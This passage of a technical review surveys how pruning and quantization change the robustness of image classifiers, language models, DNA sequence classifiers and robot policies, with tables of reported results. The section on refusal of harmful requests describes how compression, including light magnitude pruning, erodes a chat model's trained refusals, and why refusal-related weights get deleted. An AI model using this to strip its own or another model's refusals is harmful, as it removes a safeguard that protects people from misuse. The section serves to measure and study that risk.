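In the same ResNet-50 results, pruning did no more damage on ImageNet-V2, which tests natural distribution shift with newly collected photographs of the familiar kind, than on clean images. When magnitude pruning left 44% of the weights, the network lost 3.2 points on ImageNet-C but none on ImageNet-V2. With 20% of its weights left, it lost 7.2 points on ImageNet-C and 3.4 on ImageNet-V2, almost the same as the 3.5 it lost on clean images.

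This agrees with the frequency results. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues found that CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, differs from the original mainly at low frequencies, and that clean accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well for such shifts. A pruning method that helps only against noise is therefore unlikely to help on CIFAR-10.1.

Changes of style can give a different result. Hoffmann and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and a second, stronger form of image alteration, and removed half its weights. They tested it on 100 of the ImageNet classes. The table gives error rates, so lower is better:

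| Network | Weights | Clean | Corrupted | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense ResNet-50 | 22.4 million | 6.2% | 20.6% | 40.9% |
| ResNet-50, half the weights removed | 11.1 million | 7.3% | 20.8% | 45.0% |
| ResNet-18, trained to imitate the ResNet-50 | 11.2 million | 10.6% | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| ResNet-18, trained directly | 11.2 million | 13.0% | 28.0% | 53.6% |

Pruning barely changed the error on corrupted images but raised it by 4.1 points on ImageNet-R, which contains images such as paintings, toys and cartoons. Training on altered images probably protected the network more against corruptions than against new styles. Testing only on corruptions would have missed most of the increase in error. The pruned network still did much better on every test than either dense network of the same size.

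Hoffmann and colleagues also adapted HYDRA by learning its importance scores on the altered images instead of on attacks. The adapted method removed 90% of a ResNet-18's weights with little loss of accuracy on corrupted images or ImageNet-R, and it outperformed magnitude pruning on both. Hooker and colleagues measured large losses at 90% sparsity in networks without such training.

Much less is known about vision transformers. Their clean accuracy holds up well under moderate pruning. In *OATS* (2024), removing 40% of the weights from DinoV2-Giant, a transformer with 1.14 billion parameters, lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 86.55% to between 86.32% and 86.46%, depending on the method. Those tests used only ordinary ImageNet images, and in the ResNet results, clean accuracy was a poor guide to accuracy on noisy images or new styles. Wu and colleagues report that dynamic sparse training also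 improves the corruption robustness of DeiT, a smaller transformer.

*When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) compares two convolutional networks and two transformers on 17 sets of distorted images. The smaller models were generally more stable under pruning than the larger ones. This seems to conflict with the view of Diffenderfer and colleagues that robust pruning needs a large starting network, but the study covers only four models and one pruning technique, which is too few to settle the question.

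*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) traces the effective robustness of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to about 20% of the directions in its internal representation. Removing the other directions had little effect on effective robustness or accuracy. This suggests that a transformer could be made smaller without losing its robustness to natural shift, but deleting individual weights might still damage the directions that robustness depends on.

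Several recent papers on transformers study token pruning, which discards parts of the image during computation but keeps all the weights. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) examines how this affects accuracy on the group of images where a model does worst, such as birds on an unusual background. Its results may not apply to weight pruning. For segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *When Token Compression Breaks* (2026) notes that earlier work on pruned transformers did not systematically test common corruptions.

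## Quantized networks on noisy and shifted images

Rounding a network to 8 bits usually raises or lowers its accuracy on noisy or unfamiliar images only modestly. At 4 bits or fewer, losses are common and can be several times larger than the loss on clean images. Most of the reported gains come from experiments that also retrained some or all of the networks, so rounding may not be the cause.

### Better on noise, worse on new styles

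The largest study, *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues, 2025), reports both a gain and a loss. It applied 16 quantization methods, eight PTQ and eight QAT, to ten vision-language models. Such models, including CLIP, pick the class description that best matches an image, so they need no training on the test classes. The methods stored weights in 8, 6 or 4 bits and activations in 8. Repeating this with different random seeds and calibration data gave about 8,640 quantized models.

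The researchers simulated the rounding because graphics processors lack fast arithmetic for several of these formats. One existing 8-bit library halved the memory that a small CLIP model used but made the model four times slower.

Among the W8A8 models that kept their clean accuracy, accuracy on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images rose by an average of 8.9% in relative terms (for example, from 50% to about 54.5%). Accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch fell slightly in most models.

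The models differed widely in how much rounding they tolerated. Those that lost little accuracy when the researchers deleted random weights also lost little under post-training quantization, with a correlation of 0.91. Spare capacity therefore seems to protect against both deletion and rounding. A small model trained on carefully filtered data tolerated rounding better than a larger one trained on noisy web data, so spare capacity did not depend only on size.

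### Rounding as a filter

Bouguerra and colleagues explain the gain and the loss by the same mechanism. Before choosing a class, a model turns the image into a list of several hundred numbers, its representation. Singular value decomposition splits this into perpendicular components, ordered by how much they vary from image to image. The explanation then has four steps:

1. Rounding adds errors of roughly the same size to every component.
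2. Strong components vary far more than this and survive. Weak components vary less, so the errors drown them.
3. If training continues with rounding, the model learns to rely more on the strong components.
4. Strong components carry coarse features such as overall shape, while weak ones carry fine detail. The model becomes less sensitive to noise but loses details that it needs for unusual images.

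To measure the second step, they compared the signal with the rounding error in each component k:

SQNRₖ = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / error power)

Suppose a representation has two components, with typical sizes of 1.0 and 0.2, and rounding shifts each by 0.3. The ratio of signal power to error power is 11 (10.5 decibels) for the strong component and 0.44 (−3.5 decibels) for the weak one. The shift can lower the strong component only to 0.7, but it can reverse the sign of the weak one, from 0.2 to −0.1.

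Now suppose the model is right when its score is positive. The original model multiplies the weak component by 5 before adding it to the strong one, and retraining with rounding reduces this multiplier to 1. Leaving out the rounding errors themselves, the scores are:

| Image | Strong component | Weak component | Original score | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
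| Noisy photograph | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unusual drawing | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

Retraining corrects the error on the noisy photograph but causes one on the drawing. Rounding alone would leave the multiplier at 5, so a rounding error of 0.3 in the weak component would shift the score by 1.5. Rounding alone could help only if it happened to set the weak component close to zero.

The measurements support the first three steps. The ratio of signal to rounding error fell steadily from the strongest components to the weakest. The researchers also used one CLIP model to classify ImageNet images with only some of the components. The quantized versions were more accurate than the original when using the eight strongest components, but less accurate when using only the components beyond the 64th.

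### Other explanations for the gain

The 8.9% figure covers only W8A8 models that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on unshifted data. Across all runs, accuracy fell by more than 5% in 44.1% of PTQ evaluations and 25.0% of QAT evaluations, so a developer cannot count on getting a model that the figure describes. The selection may also inflate the gain, because a model that happens to do well on clean CIFAR-10 images after rounding will probably do well on damaged ones too.

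Further training is another possible cause, because the QAT methods continued training on 1,000 captioned images and the original models did not have this extra training. Training a full-precision copy on the same images would separate the effect of training from that of rounding.

The artificial corruptions were applied to CIFAR-10's small images, whereas the natural shifts came from ImageNet, and quantization generally did better on low-resolution datasets even without corruption. The researchers used four corruptions at medium severity, compared with the usual 15 at five severities. Two of the four, brightness and contrast, mostly affect low frequencies, where a filter that removes fine detail should help little.

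The fourth step has the least support. Bouguerra and colleagues measured strong and weak components of the representation, which may not match coarse and fine detail in the image, whereas the Fourier test on pruned networks measured sensitivity to image detail directly. The ImageNet-Sketch result is also hard to reconcile with their account, because a model that relies more on shape than on texture should do better on the dataset's drawings, yet accuracy fell.

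### From 8 bits to 2

Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet show no comparable gain under corruption. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *RobustMQ*, tested four architectures with three QAT methods at 2, 4, 6 and 8 bits, for both weights and activations. Twelve of the 48 networks failed to train, nine of them at 2 bits. These are the accuracies of a ResNet-50 quantized with LSQ (learned step size quantization), which learns the scale of each rounding grid during training:

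| Test | 32-bit | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.63% | 77.54% | 77.36% | 76.99% | 69.83% |
| PGD, budget 0.5/255 | 25.28% | 27.99% | 30.90% | 37.78% | 48.25% |
| All attacks combined, smallest budgets | 3.01% | 3.48% | 4.38% | 7.22% | 11.12% |
| ImageNet-C, all 15 corruptions | 40.37% | 40.06% | 40.04% | 39.48% | 29.64% |

Lower precision improved accuracy under attack and reduced it under corruption. The 2-bit network was 23 points more accurate than the original under PGD, but only 8 points more accurate when an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly under every attack, including AutoAttack. Gradient masking could account for some of the remaining lead. When the attacks were allowed larger perturbations, the accuracy of nearly all the networks fell to almost zero.

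On ImageNet-C, the 4-bit network was 0.9 points less accurate than the full-precision network, although it was slightly more accurate on clean images. The 2-bit network lost 10.7 points on ImageNet-C and 6.8 on clean images. Predictions also became less steady when an image changed gradually over a sequence of frames. The full-precision network switched its answer between neighbouring frames 7.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the 4-bit network and 20.7% for the 2-bit network.

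Retraining may explain part of the accuracy loss at higher precision. With all three methods, quantizing a ResNet-18 to 8 bits lowered its accuracy on images with defocus blur from 28.3% to about 26%. Rounding to 8 bits should have little effect by itself, but every method also retrained the network on ordinary ImageNet images, which may have made it less robust to blur. Under Gaussian noise, the same network stayed within about one point of its original 25.9% accuracy from 8 bits down to 4, but fell to between 15.4% and 19.9% at 2 bits, so rounding did not protect it from noise at any precision.

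Xiao and colleagues also found that quantized networks were more sensitive to the software that decodes and resizes images. Resizing with a cruder method than the one used in training did the most harm. Developers can avoid this loss by preparing images on the device the same way as in training.

### Gains from fine-tuning

Compression can appear to improve robustness when fine-tuning improves the network as a whole. *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs* (Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) tests 15 ways of compressing a ResNet-50, a VGG-19 and a MobileNetV2. It reports that 69% of the compressed networks did at least as well as the originals on corrupted images.

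Their corruption score divides each network's errors by those of its own uncompressed version, so 105 means about 5% more errors. The table averages the three architectures:

| Compression | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corruption score | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, corruption score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2% | 100 | 69.1% | 100 |
| 8-bit PTQ | 84.2% | 105.5 | 64.4% | 109.0 |
| 50% pruning with fine-tuning | 88.2% | 88.0 | 70.1% | 98.0 |
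| The same, then 8-bit PTQ | 87.3% | 94.0 | 66.5% | 105.4 |
| Pruning, then 8-bit QAT | 88.2% | 88.8 | 70.5% | 97.3 |
| 8-bit QAT alone | 73.5% | 141.8 | 58.5% | 117.2 |

Post-training quantization (PTQ), the only method without further training, increased errors on corrupted images in both the original and already pruned networks. Most of the methods that reduced these errors also raised accuracy on clean images, by up to three points on CIFAR-10. The original networks therefore had room to improve, and more training without compression might have helped them as much.

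The poor result for 8-bit QAT alone probably reflects a problem with the conversion to 8-bit integers. The networks scored 88.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images before conversion, and the pruned ones went through the same conversion without a similar loss of accuracy.

### Pruning, distillation and rounding under the same shift

Few experiments compare different kinds of compression on the same shifted images. *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (Shen, Edalati and colleagues, 2024) does so using Office-31, a collection of images of 31 kinds of office object from Amazon's website, a webcam and a digital SLR camera. The researchers fine-tuned ResNets pretrained on ImageNet on one of these sources and tested them on the others.

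They compared filter pruning, distillation (training a small network to imitate a large one) and 8-bit PTQ. These are the accuracies for a ResNet-50 trained on the Amazon images. The quantization test used a separate measurement of the original network, so the table lists it twice:

| Network | Amazon | Webcam | SLR camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, pruning and distillation test | 90.0% | 68.9% | 71.9% |
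| Filter pruning, 53% of parameters removed | 87.9% | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Filter pruning, 81% removed | 75.4% | 19.4% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-18 distilled from it, 53% smaller | 90.4% | 58.0% | 57.6% |
| Original, quantization test | 90.0% | 72.5% | 75.3% |
| 8-bit PTQ | 87.2% | 71.5% | 72.7% |

PTQ lowered accuracy by 1.0 and 2.6 points on the new sources, while pruning half the network lowered it by 10 to 15. The quantized network was also smaller, at about a quarter of the original's memory. The distilled network had the highest accuracy on Amazon images but lost 11 to 14 points on the others, so accuracy on familiar images was again a poor predictor of accuracy on new ones.

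A likely reason is that PTQ leaves the features learned from ImageNet almost intact. Pruning deletes many of them, and the later retraining used fewer than 2,600 Amazon photographs, from which the network can learn little about webcam images. If so, PTQ would have a smaller advantage when networks can be retrained on large and varied data.

In Shen and colleagues' tests, pruning a large network to a small size worked especially badly. When both networks were pruned to 4.51 million parameters, ResNet-18 averaged 66.2% on unfamiliar sources and ResNet-152 averaged 20.1%. Pruning had removed 60% of ResNet-18's parameters and 92% of ResNet-152's, so the gap reflects the amount of pruning as well as the starting network.

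They also attacked the quantized networks. The C&W attack reduced the original ResNet-50's accuracy to 0% but left the 8-bit version's at 87.5%, a difference they attribute to gradient masking.

### Rotation before rounding

Rotation spreads out the few very large values that would otherwise force a coarse grid on all the others. It multiplies the activations x by a matrix R that preserves lengths and multiplies the weights W by its transpose, so the layer's output stays the same before rounding:

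(xR)(RᵀW) = xW

On a 4-bit grid whose largest value is 8, the levels are 1.14 apart, so the last three of the activations (8, 0.4, 0.2, −0.2) round to 0. A suitable rotation turns the activations into (4.2, 4.0, 4.2, 3.6). The grid now has to reach only 4.2, so the spacing shrinks to 0.6, and rounding gives (4.2, 4.2, 4.2, 3.6). Rotating back yields (8.1, 0.3, 0.3, −0.3), in which the small values are slightly wrong but no longer 0.

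In tests by Bouguerra and colleagues, simple PTQ reduced accuracy by more than 5% in 62.0% of evaluations, compared with 5.6% for PTQ with rotation. When rotation was combined with LSQ, which mainly adjusts the scales of the quantization grids, accuracy never fell by that much. Rotation also preserved more of the medium-strength components.

The combined method also limited a problem with misleading backgrounds. CounterAnimal is a collection of animal photographs divided into those with usual backgrounds and those with unusual ones. The researchers measured the relative gap between the two:

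gap = (accuracy on usual backgrounds − accuracy on unusual ones) / accuracy on usual backgrounds

A model that scores 80% and 60% has a gap of 25%. Quantization widened the gap by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Method | W8A8 | W6A8 | W4A8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple PTQ | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| QAT | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation with LSQ | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

With 8-bit or 6-bit weights, rotation with LSQ had no measurable effect on the gap. At 4 bits it widened the gap, but by less than half as much as the other methods.

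### Training with rounding for new domains

Rounding weights during training might also make a network generalize better. In *QT-DoG*, Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on images in several styles or from several places, then tested it on a style or place absent from the training data. Rounding the weights to 7 bits, starting partway through training, raised average accuracy across five datasets from 63.8% to 66.2%.

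They argue that rounding steers training towards flat regions of the loss, much as the weight shifts in AdaSAP do. For a single weight at a minimum, a rounding error Δ raises the loss by about

½ · h · Δ²,

where h is the curvature. With an error of 0.1, a curvature of 2 adds 0.01 to the loss, while a curvature of 200 adds 1. Training with rounding therefore penalizes sharp minima. Their measurements did find a flatter loss than ordinary training produced, on both familiar and unseen domains.

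PTQ cannot have this effect, because no training follows it. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, 7-bit PTQ lowered accuracy on unseen styles from 84.7% to 83.7%, while two QAT methods raised it to 87.4% and 87.8%.

The benefit was sensitive to precision:

| Bits per weight | 32 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unseen PACS styles | 84.7% | 85.0% | 87.8% | 86.5% | 85.3% | 84.3% | 83.3% | 82.8% |

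The 2.8-point jump between 8 and 7 bits is hard to explain by flatness, since rounding errors only double. Javed and colleagues identified 7 bits as the best setting by comparing accuracy on the unseen domains, so some of its lead may be due to chance. They also tried adding random noise to the weights instead of rounding them. Accuracy peaked at only 85.6% and fell with more noise, so noise alone does not explain the gain either.

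Other methods find flat regions without rounding. SWAD, which averages the weights from different stages of training, reached 66.9% on the same five collections at full precision. The 7-bit network comes close to this with less than a quarter of the memory. An ensemble of five 7-bit networks reached 68.4% and used 1.1 times the memory of one full-precision network.

Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Meets OOD*, found that QAT did harm instead. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained without labels, because they consider ImageNet pretraining a leak of information about the test domains. They also rounded activations as well as weights. Their remedy, FQAT, adds a training objective that favours flat regions. These are accuracies on unseen domains, including those of DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles:

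| Test | Full precision | LSQ | LSQ with flatness objective | FQAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, W8A8 | 40.95% | 39.10% | 41.10% | 41.27% |
| DomainNet, W4A4 | 40.95% | 39.14% | 40.07% | 40.60% |
| PACS, W5A5 | 85.29% | 57.38% | 58.69% | 60.41% |
| PACS, W4A4 | 85.29% | 57.40% | 55.66% | 59.42% |

The choice of pretraining affects accuracy. When Jiang and colleagues switched to an ImageNet-pretrained network, 4-bit accuracy on PACS paintings rose from 51.07% to 76.51%. This does not fully settle the disagreement, because the two groups also rounded different parts of the network to different precisions.

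Coarse rounding may not be the main problem in these results, because LSQ scored almost the same with 4 and 8 bits on DomainNet, and with 4 and 5 bits on PACS. On PACS, accuracy on the training styles also dropped by 16 points, so the retraining itself may have gone badly.

Adding the flatness objective to ordinary QAT sometimes worsened performance. Jiang and colleagues found that the two sets of gradients often pushed the scale of a rounding grid in opposite directions and cancelled out. FQAT tracks how often the ordinary gradient changes sign. When the sign rarely changes, FQAT temporarily drops that gradient and adjusts the scale using only the flatness objective. At 8 bits on DomainNet, FQAT slightly outperformed the full-precision network, but that network was trained without the flatness objective, so rounding may not have contributed to the gain.

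### Correcting a finished network

A developer who has already quantized a network may not want to retrain it. In *Recti-Q*, Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin (2026) keep the quantized weights fixed and train a small correction to the class scores. They designed the method for robots' image classifiers and did not test it on the policies that choose the robots' actions.

If u is the list of features that enters the last layer and z_q the quantized network's scores, the corrected scores are

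z = z_q + (α / r) · B A u.

A reduces the features to r numbers, B turns these into one correction per class, and α sets the strength of the corrections. B starts at zero, so training begins with the quantized network's own scores. For a DeiT-Small transformer with 384 features and 1,000 classes, r = 64 adds 64 × (384 + 1,000), or about 89,000, parameters. These take up 0.34 megabytes, compared with 26 megabytes for the quantized network.

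The researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits by PTQ and trained the correction on 5% of ImageNet's ordinary training images. These are the accuracies of DeiT-Small on clean images and on the corruptions where it lost most, at the highest severity:

| Test | Full precision | 4-bit weights | With Recti-Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.85% | 78.94% | not reported |
| Contrast | 39.46% | 33.84% | 36.52% |
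| Gaussian noise | 33.18% | 28.88% | 29.30% |
| Shot noise | 30.36% | 26.30% | 26.67% |
| Impulse noise | 32.82% | 28.92% | 29.19% |

Rounding lowered accuracy by about four points under each kind of noise but by less than one on clean images. Bouguerra and colleagues instead reported a gain, in a network with coarser weights and no retraining. Recti-Q recovered nearly half the loss under contrast changes but about a tenth or less under noise.

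The largest gain was on a ResNet-50, where Recti-Q raised accuracy under impulse noise from 19.68% to 27.04%. Rounding had lowered this network's accuracy by only 0.15 points, so the correction must have done more than repair rounding errors. The network was also hardly quantized, since its size fell only from 97.8 to 91.0 megabytes, about what rounding just the last layer would save. Adding the same correction to full-precision networks would show how much of the benefit is specific to quantization.

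On PACS, the 4-bit DeiT-Small lost 4.0 points on sketches, and Recti-Q recovered 1.2 of them. Because PACS has only seven classes, a correction of this size can represent any change to the last layer's weights, so on this dataset the method amounts to retraining that layer.

The correction can use only the information that reaches the last layer. With 3-bit weights, it raised average accuracy on the four corruptions in the table from 12.05% to 14.24%. With 2-bit weights, clean accuracy had already fallen to 4.61%, and the correction raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 0.21% to 0.33%.

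## Compressed language models and robot policies

Most of the pruned image classifiers got further training after pruning, and many of the rounded ones trained with the rounding simulated. Large language models seldom get either, because training them costs too much. Training the two smallest Llama 2 models took about half a million GPU hours, while rounding a model with 13 billion parameters to 4 bits takes half an hour on one processor, according to Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding Compressed Trust*. Developers therefore compress the finished model, usually with a small calibration set of text. Four methods are common:

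- Wanda prunes by the size of each weight times the size of its input. A weight of 0.2 with a typical input of 5 scores 1.0 and outranks a weight of 0.6 with a typical input of 1.
- SparseGPT also prunes, but adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the deleted ones.
- GPTQ makes a similar adjustment while it rounds weights.
- AWQ rescales weights before rounding, so that those with large inputs lose less precision.

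### What counts as a small change to text

Text has no equivalent of shifting every pixel by 8/255. An attacker has to replace whole letters or words, and a single swap can change the correct answer, for example from "good" to "bad". *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) defines robustness relative to a set of permitted attacks:

adversarial robustness = 1 − the highest risk that any permitted attack causes

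If three permitted attacks cause errors on 10%, 25% and 40% of questions, robustness is 0.6. Allowing a fourth attack can lower this score but cannot raise it, so scores measured with different sets of attacks are not comparable.

Most studies of compressed language models run no new attack. They use fixed benchmarks such as AdvGLUE, a set of language-understanding questions that earlier attacks reworded to fool other models. These tests differ from the image tests in several ways:

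| Test | Closest image test | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words or letters | Attack within a budget | No common budget, and the right answer may change |
| Fixed adversarial questions | Transfer attack | The questions do not target the compressed model's own errors |
| Requests that a model should refuse | None | The test measures trained refusal, not accuracy |
| Changed style or later events | Natural distribution shift | Later events also test missing knowledge |
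| Robot tasks with altered scenes | Corruptions and natural shift | Errors can build up over hundreds of steps |

### Robustness scores after compression

Hong and colleagues compressed three models with 13 billion parameters and tested them on adversarial questions, shifted data and six other aspects of trustworthiness. Rounding to 8 bits lowered scores by less than 3 points on every measure. Removing half the weights in the 2:4 pattern lowered scores by more than 5 points on at least three measures. They tested one of the models, Llama 2 Chat, at lower precision, and at 4 bits its scores stayed within 5 points of the original's.

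At 3 bits, GPTQ lowered that model's score on a general knowledge test by about 8 points and its score on shifted data by about 30. Hong and colleagues traced the larger loss to poor instruction-following. The model wrote "neg" or nothing instead of the required "negative", and the test counted this as an error. An image classifier cannot fail this way because it always picks one of its classes. With AWQ, the 3-bit model lost at most 5 points on either robustness test.

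Two studies from 2026 tested newer models with TrustLLM, a benchmark that includes AdvGLUE, noisy instructions and shifted data. They are Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, and von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UNICOMP*. The table gives the share of the original model's robustness score that remained after compression:

| Model | Compression | Lin, Zhu and colleagues | von Rad and colleagues |
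|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2:4 pruning, SparseGPT | 79% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2:4 pruning, Wanda | 66% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit GPTQ | not tested | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4-bit AWQ | not tested | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2:4 pruning, SparseGPT | 80% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2:4 pruning, Wanda | 84% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit GPTQ | 102% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4-bit AWQ | 101% | 102% |

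Both studies found that 4-bit rounding did almost no harm and that pruning hurt Llama, but their results for pruning Qwen differed. Lin, Zhu and colleagues calibrated on Wikipedia text, while von Rad and colleagues used web pages, and the two groups averaged the subtests differently. Either difference could contribute to the conflicting results. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may respond differently.

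Small models were more fragile in the tests by Lin, Zhu and colleagues. 4-bit AWQ lowered the robustness score of the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) from 62.4% to 53.3%, although GPTQ left it at 62.2%. Size predicted fragility less reliably among vision-language classifiers. The collapse at 3 bits did not recur with GPTQ, which lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B from 69.4% to 67.0% and kept Qwen2.5-3B within 0.2 points of its original score.

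Compressing a larger model can give better robustness than training a small one directly. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 67% to 69% on robustness, compared with 62% for the half-billion-parameter model at full precision. But a larger original is not always more robust. Hong and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat beat the 13-billion-parameter version by more than 5 points on both adversarial questions and shifted data, and that quantized copies of the larger model had the same weakness.

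In image classifiers, robustness often fell before clean accuracy did, but this happened less in the language models. Across 17 combinations of model and compression method, von Rad and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.86 between retained robustness and retained general performance. After Wanda removed half of Llama's weights without a fixed pattern, the model kept 84% of both its knowledge-test score and its robustness. The 2:4 pattern lowered its accuracy on one four-choice knowledge test from 61% to 28%, close to guessing, so its lower robustness score mostly reflects general damage. Tests with fixed questions may also miss a weakness that an attack on the compressed model would find.

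Compression can change many of a model's answers even when its overall accuracy stays nearly the same. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an experiment in which quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%.

Findings about model size differed on programming tasks. *Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) altered the prompts given to code-writing models and found that quantized versions were often more robust than the originals, especially among models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The main exception was the Llama family on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, where the original was more robust in 15 of 18 experiments.

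### Refusal of harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and compression can weaken this behaviour. Most tests use undisguised requests, so they measure whether the model still refuses after compression, not whether a small change to the input would make it comply.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested eight models with fewer than two billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. It estimated that the models complied with an average of 28.0% of the requests at 16 bits, 27.0% at 8 bits and 30.6% at 4 bits. One model changed much more than the average. Compared with the original, it failed to refuse 18.5 percentage points more requests at 4 bits, but 10.2 points fewer at 8 bits.

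A program that looks for typical refusal phrases recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals at 4 bits, but Abbas and colleagues put the drop at 3.6 points after correcting the program's errors with human labels. Their estimate of harmful compliance assumes that, within each group of similarly scored responses, the share of harmful ones is the same at every precision. If that share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits, the estimated rise in harmful compliance would disappear.

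Light pruning can also cost refusals. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) used magnitude pruning on single weights and reports these rates of lost refusals:

| Model | 10% sparse | 20% sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | at most 2% | at most 2% |

Image classifiers usually lose little at low sparsity. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing LLMs in the Wild* that refusal in language models depends on a small set of weights that contribute little to ordinary text prediction, so pruning methods treat them as unimportant and delete them, while the model stays fluent.

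Von Rad and colleagues' results support this account for only one model. After Wanda removed half of each model's weights, Qwen2.5-7B kept 90% of its knowledge score but only 77% of its safety score, while Llama-3.1-8B kept 84% of its knowledge score and all of its safety score. Across all 17 combinations, retained performance had almost no correlation with retained safety (−0.04). 4-bit GPTQ lowered the safety score to 84% of the original for Llama and 87% for Qwen, although both models kept their robustness. The safety score combines resistance to manipulated prompts, refusal of misuse and willingness to answer harmless questions, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another.

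Huang and colleagues also expect rounding errors to amplify an attacker's changes from layer to layer, as in image networks. The robustness scores of the 4-bit models show little evidence of this amplification, but they come from fixed questions, which are a poor way to test for it.

### Attacks on DNA classifiers

Direct attacks on quantized sequence models are rarer. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2025) ran them on models that classify DNA sequences in *GenoArmory*. They adapted two word-replacement attacks, BertAttack and TextFooler, which find the parts of a sequence that matter most to the model and replace them. They defined success rate as the relative drop in accuracy, so lowering accuracy from 80% to 16% is a success rate of 80%.

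They compared the original models with two W8A8 versions. One used ordinary rounding, and the other used a method that removes extreme values from the attention layers first:

| Model and attack | Original | Ordinary 8-bit | 8-bit with outlier removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, BertAttack | 96.23% | 59.46% | 64.71% |
| DNABERT-2, TextFooler | 92.37% | 19.90% | 21.34% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, BertAttack | 99.87% | 99.37% | 99.42% |
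| Nucleotide Transformer, TextFooler | 98.23% | 66.57% | 68.53% |

Both kinds of rounding lowered the attack success rate in every pair. Removing outliers raised it again by 0.05 to 5.25 points, but it stayed below the rate on the original models. Luo and colleagues suggest that rounding creates flat regions where small changes have no effect, and that removing outliers eliminates some of these regions.

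Gradient masking could also explain some of the lower success rates. TextFooler needs to measure precisely how much each part of the input affects the output, and Luo and colleagues think rounding disrupts these measurements, much as it disrupted Square Attack and ZOO on 8-bit image classifiers. Testing the quantized model on adversarial examples made on the original model would show how much of the drop from 92% to 20% reflects real robustness. Altering a DNA sequence may also change its biological function, so the model's new answer could be correct.

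### Robot policies on altered tasks

A robot policy turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each movement changes the next image, so a small rounding error can grow over a task, or the policy can correct it. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) measured the outcome in more than 180,000 attempts at simulated tasks, using four policies built on vision-language models.

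Bukhari and colleagues used LIBERO, a standard set of tasks, and LIBERO-plus, which changes the camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the sensor noise or the layout of objects. The unquantized policies already do worse on the altered tasks. UniVLA's success rate, for example, falls from 92.7% to 52.5%. To separate these failures from those that quantization adds, the researchers ran each quantized policy on the same altered tasks as its 16-bit original.

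The table gives changes in success rate, in percentage points. Simple rounding replaces each value with the nearest allowed one and needs no calibration data. QuantVLA and ActQuant are designed for robot policies.

| Policy | Quantization | Standard tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simple rounding, 4 bits | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| GR00T N1.5 | Simple rounding, 4 bits | +0.1 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Simple rounding, 4 bits | +0.1 | −0.6 |
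| UniVLA | Simple rounding, 4 bits | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| UniVLA | GPTQ, 4 bits | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| UniVLA | AWQ, 4 bits | −0.7 | −4.3 |
| GR00T N1.5 | QuantVLA, W4A8 | −0.2 | −4.2 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, about 4 bits | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| π0.5 | Simple rounding, 3 bits | −1.3 | −4.8 |
| π0.5 | ActQuant, about 3 bits | −2.5 | −5.3 |

Several settings that caused no significant loss on the standard tasks lowered scores by 1.5 to 4.3 points on the altered ones. Three of the four policies nevertheless remained robust after simple 4-bit rounding, and neither AWQ nor GPTQ was significantly more robust than simple rounding on any of them. With 8-bit weights, all four policies performed about as well as the originals.

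UniVLA chooses its actions one after another from a fixed set of codes, whereas the other three policies output continuous movements. A rounding error that would only slightly shift a continuous movement could make UniVLA choose a different code. This explanation is a guess, because the comparison includes only one such policy.

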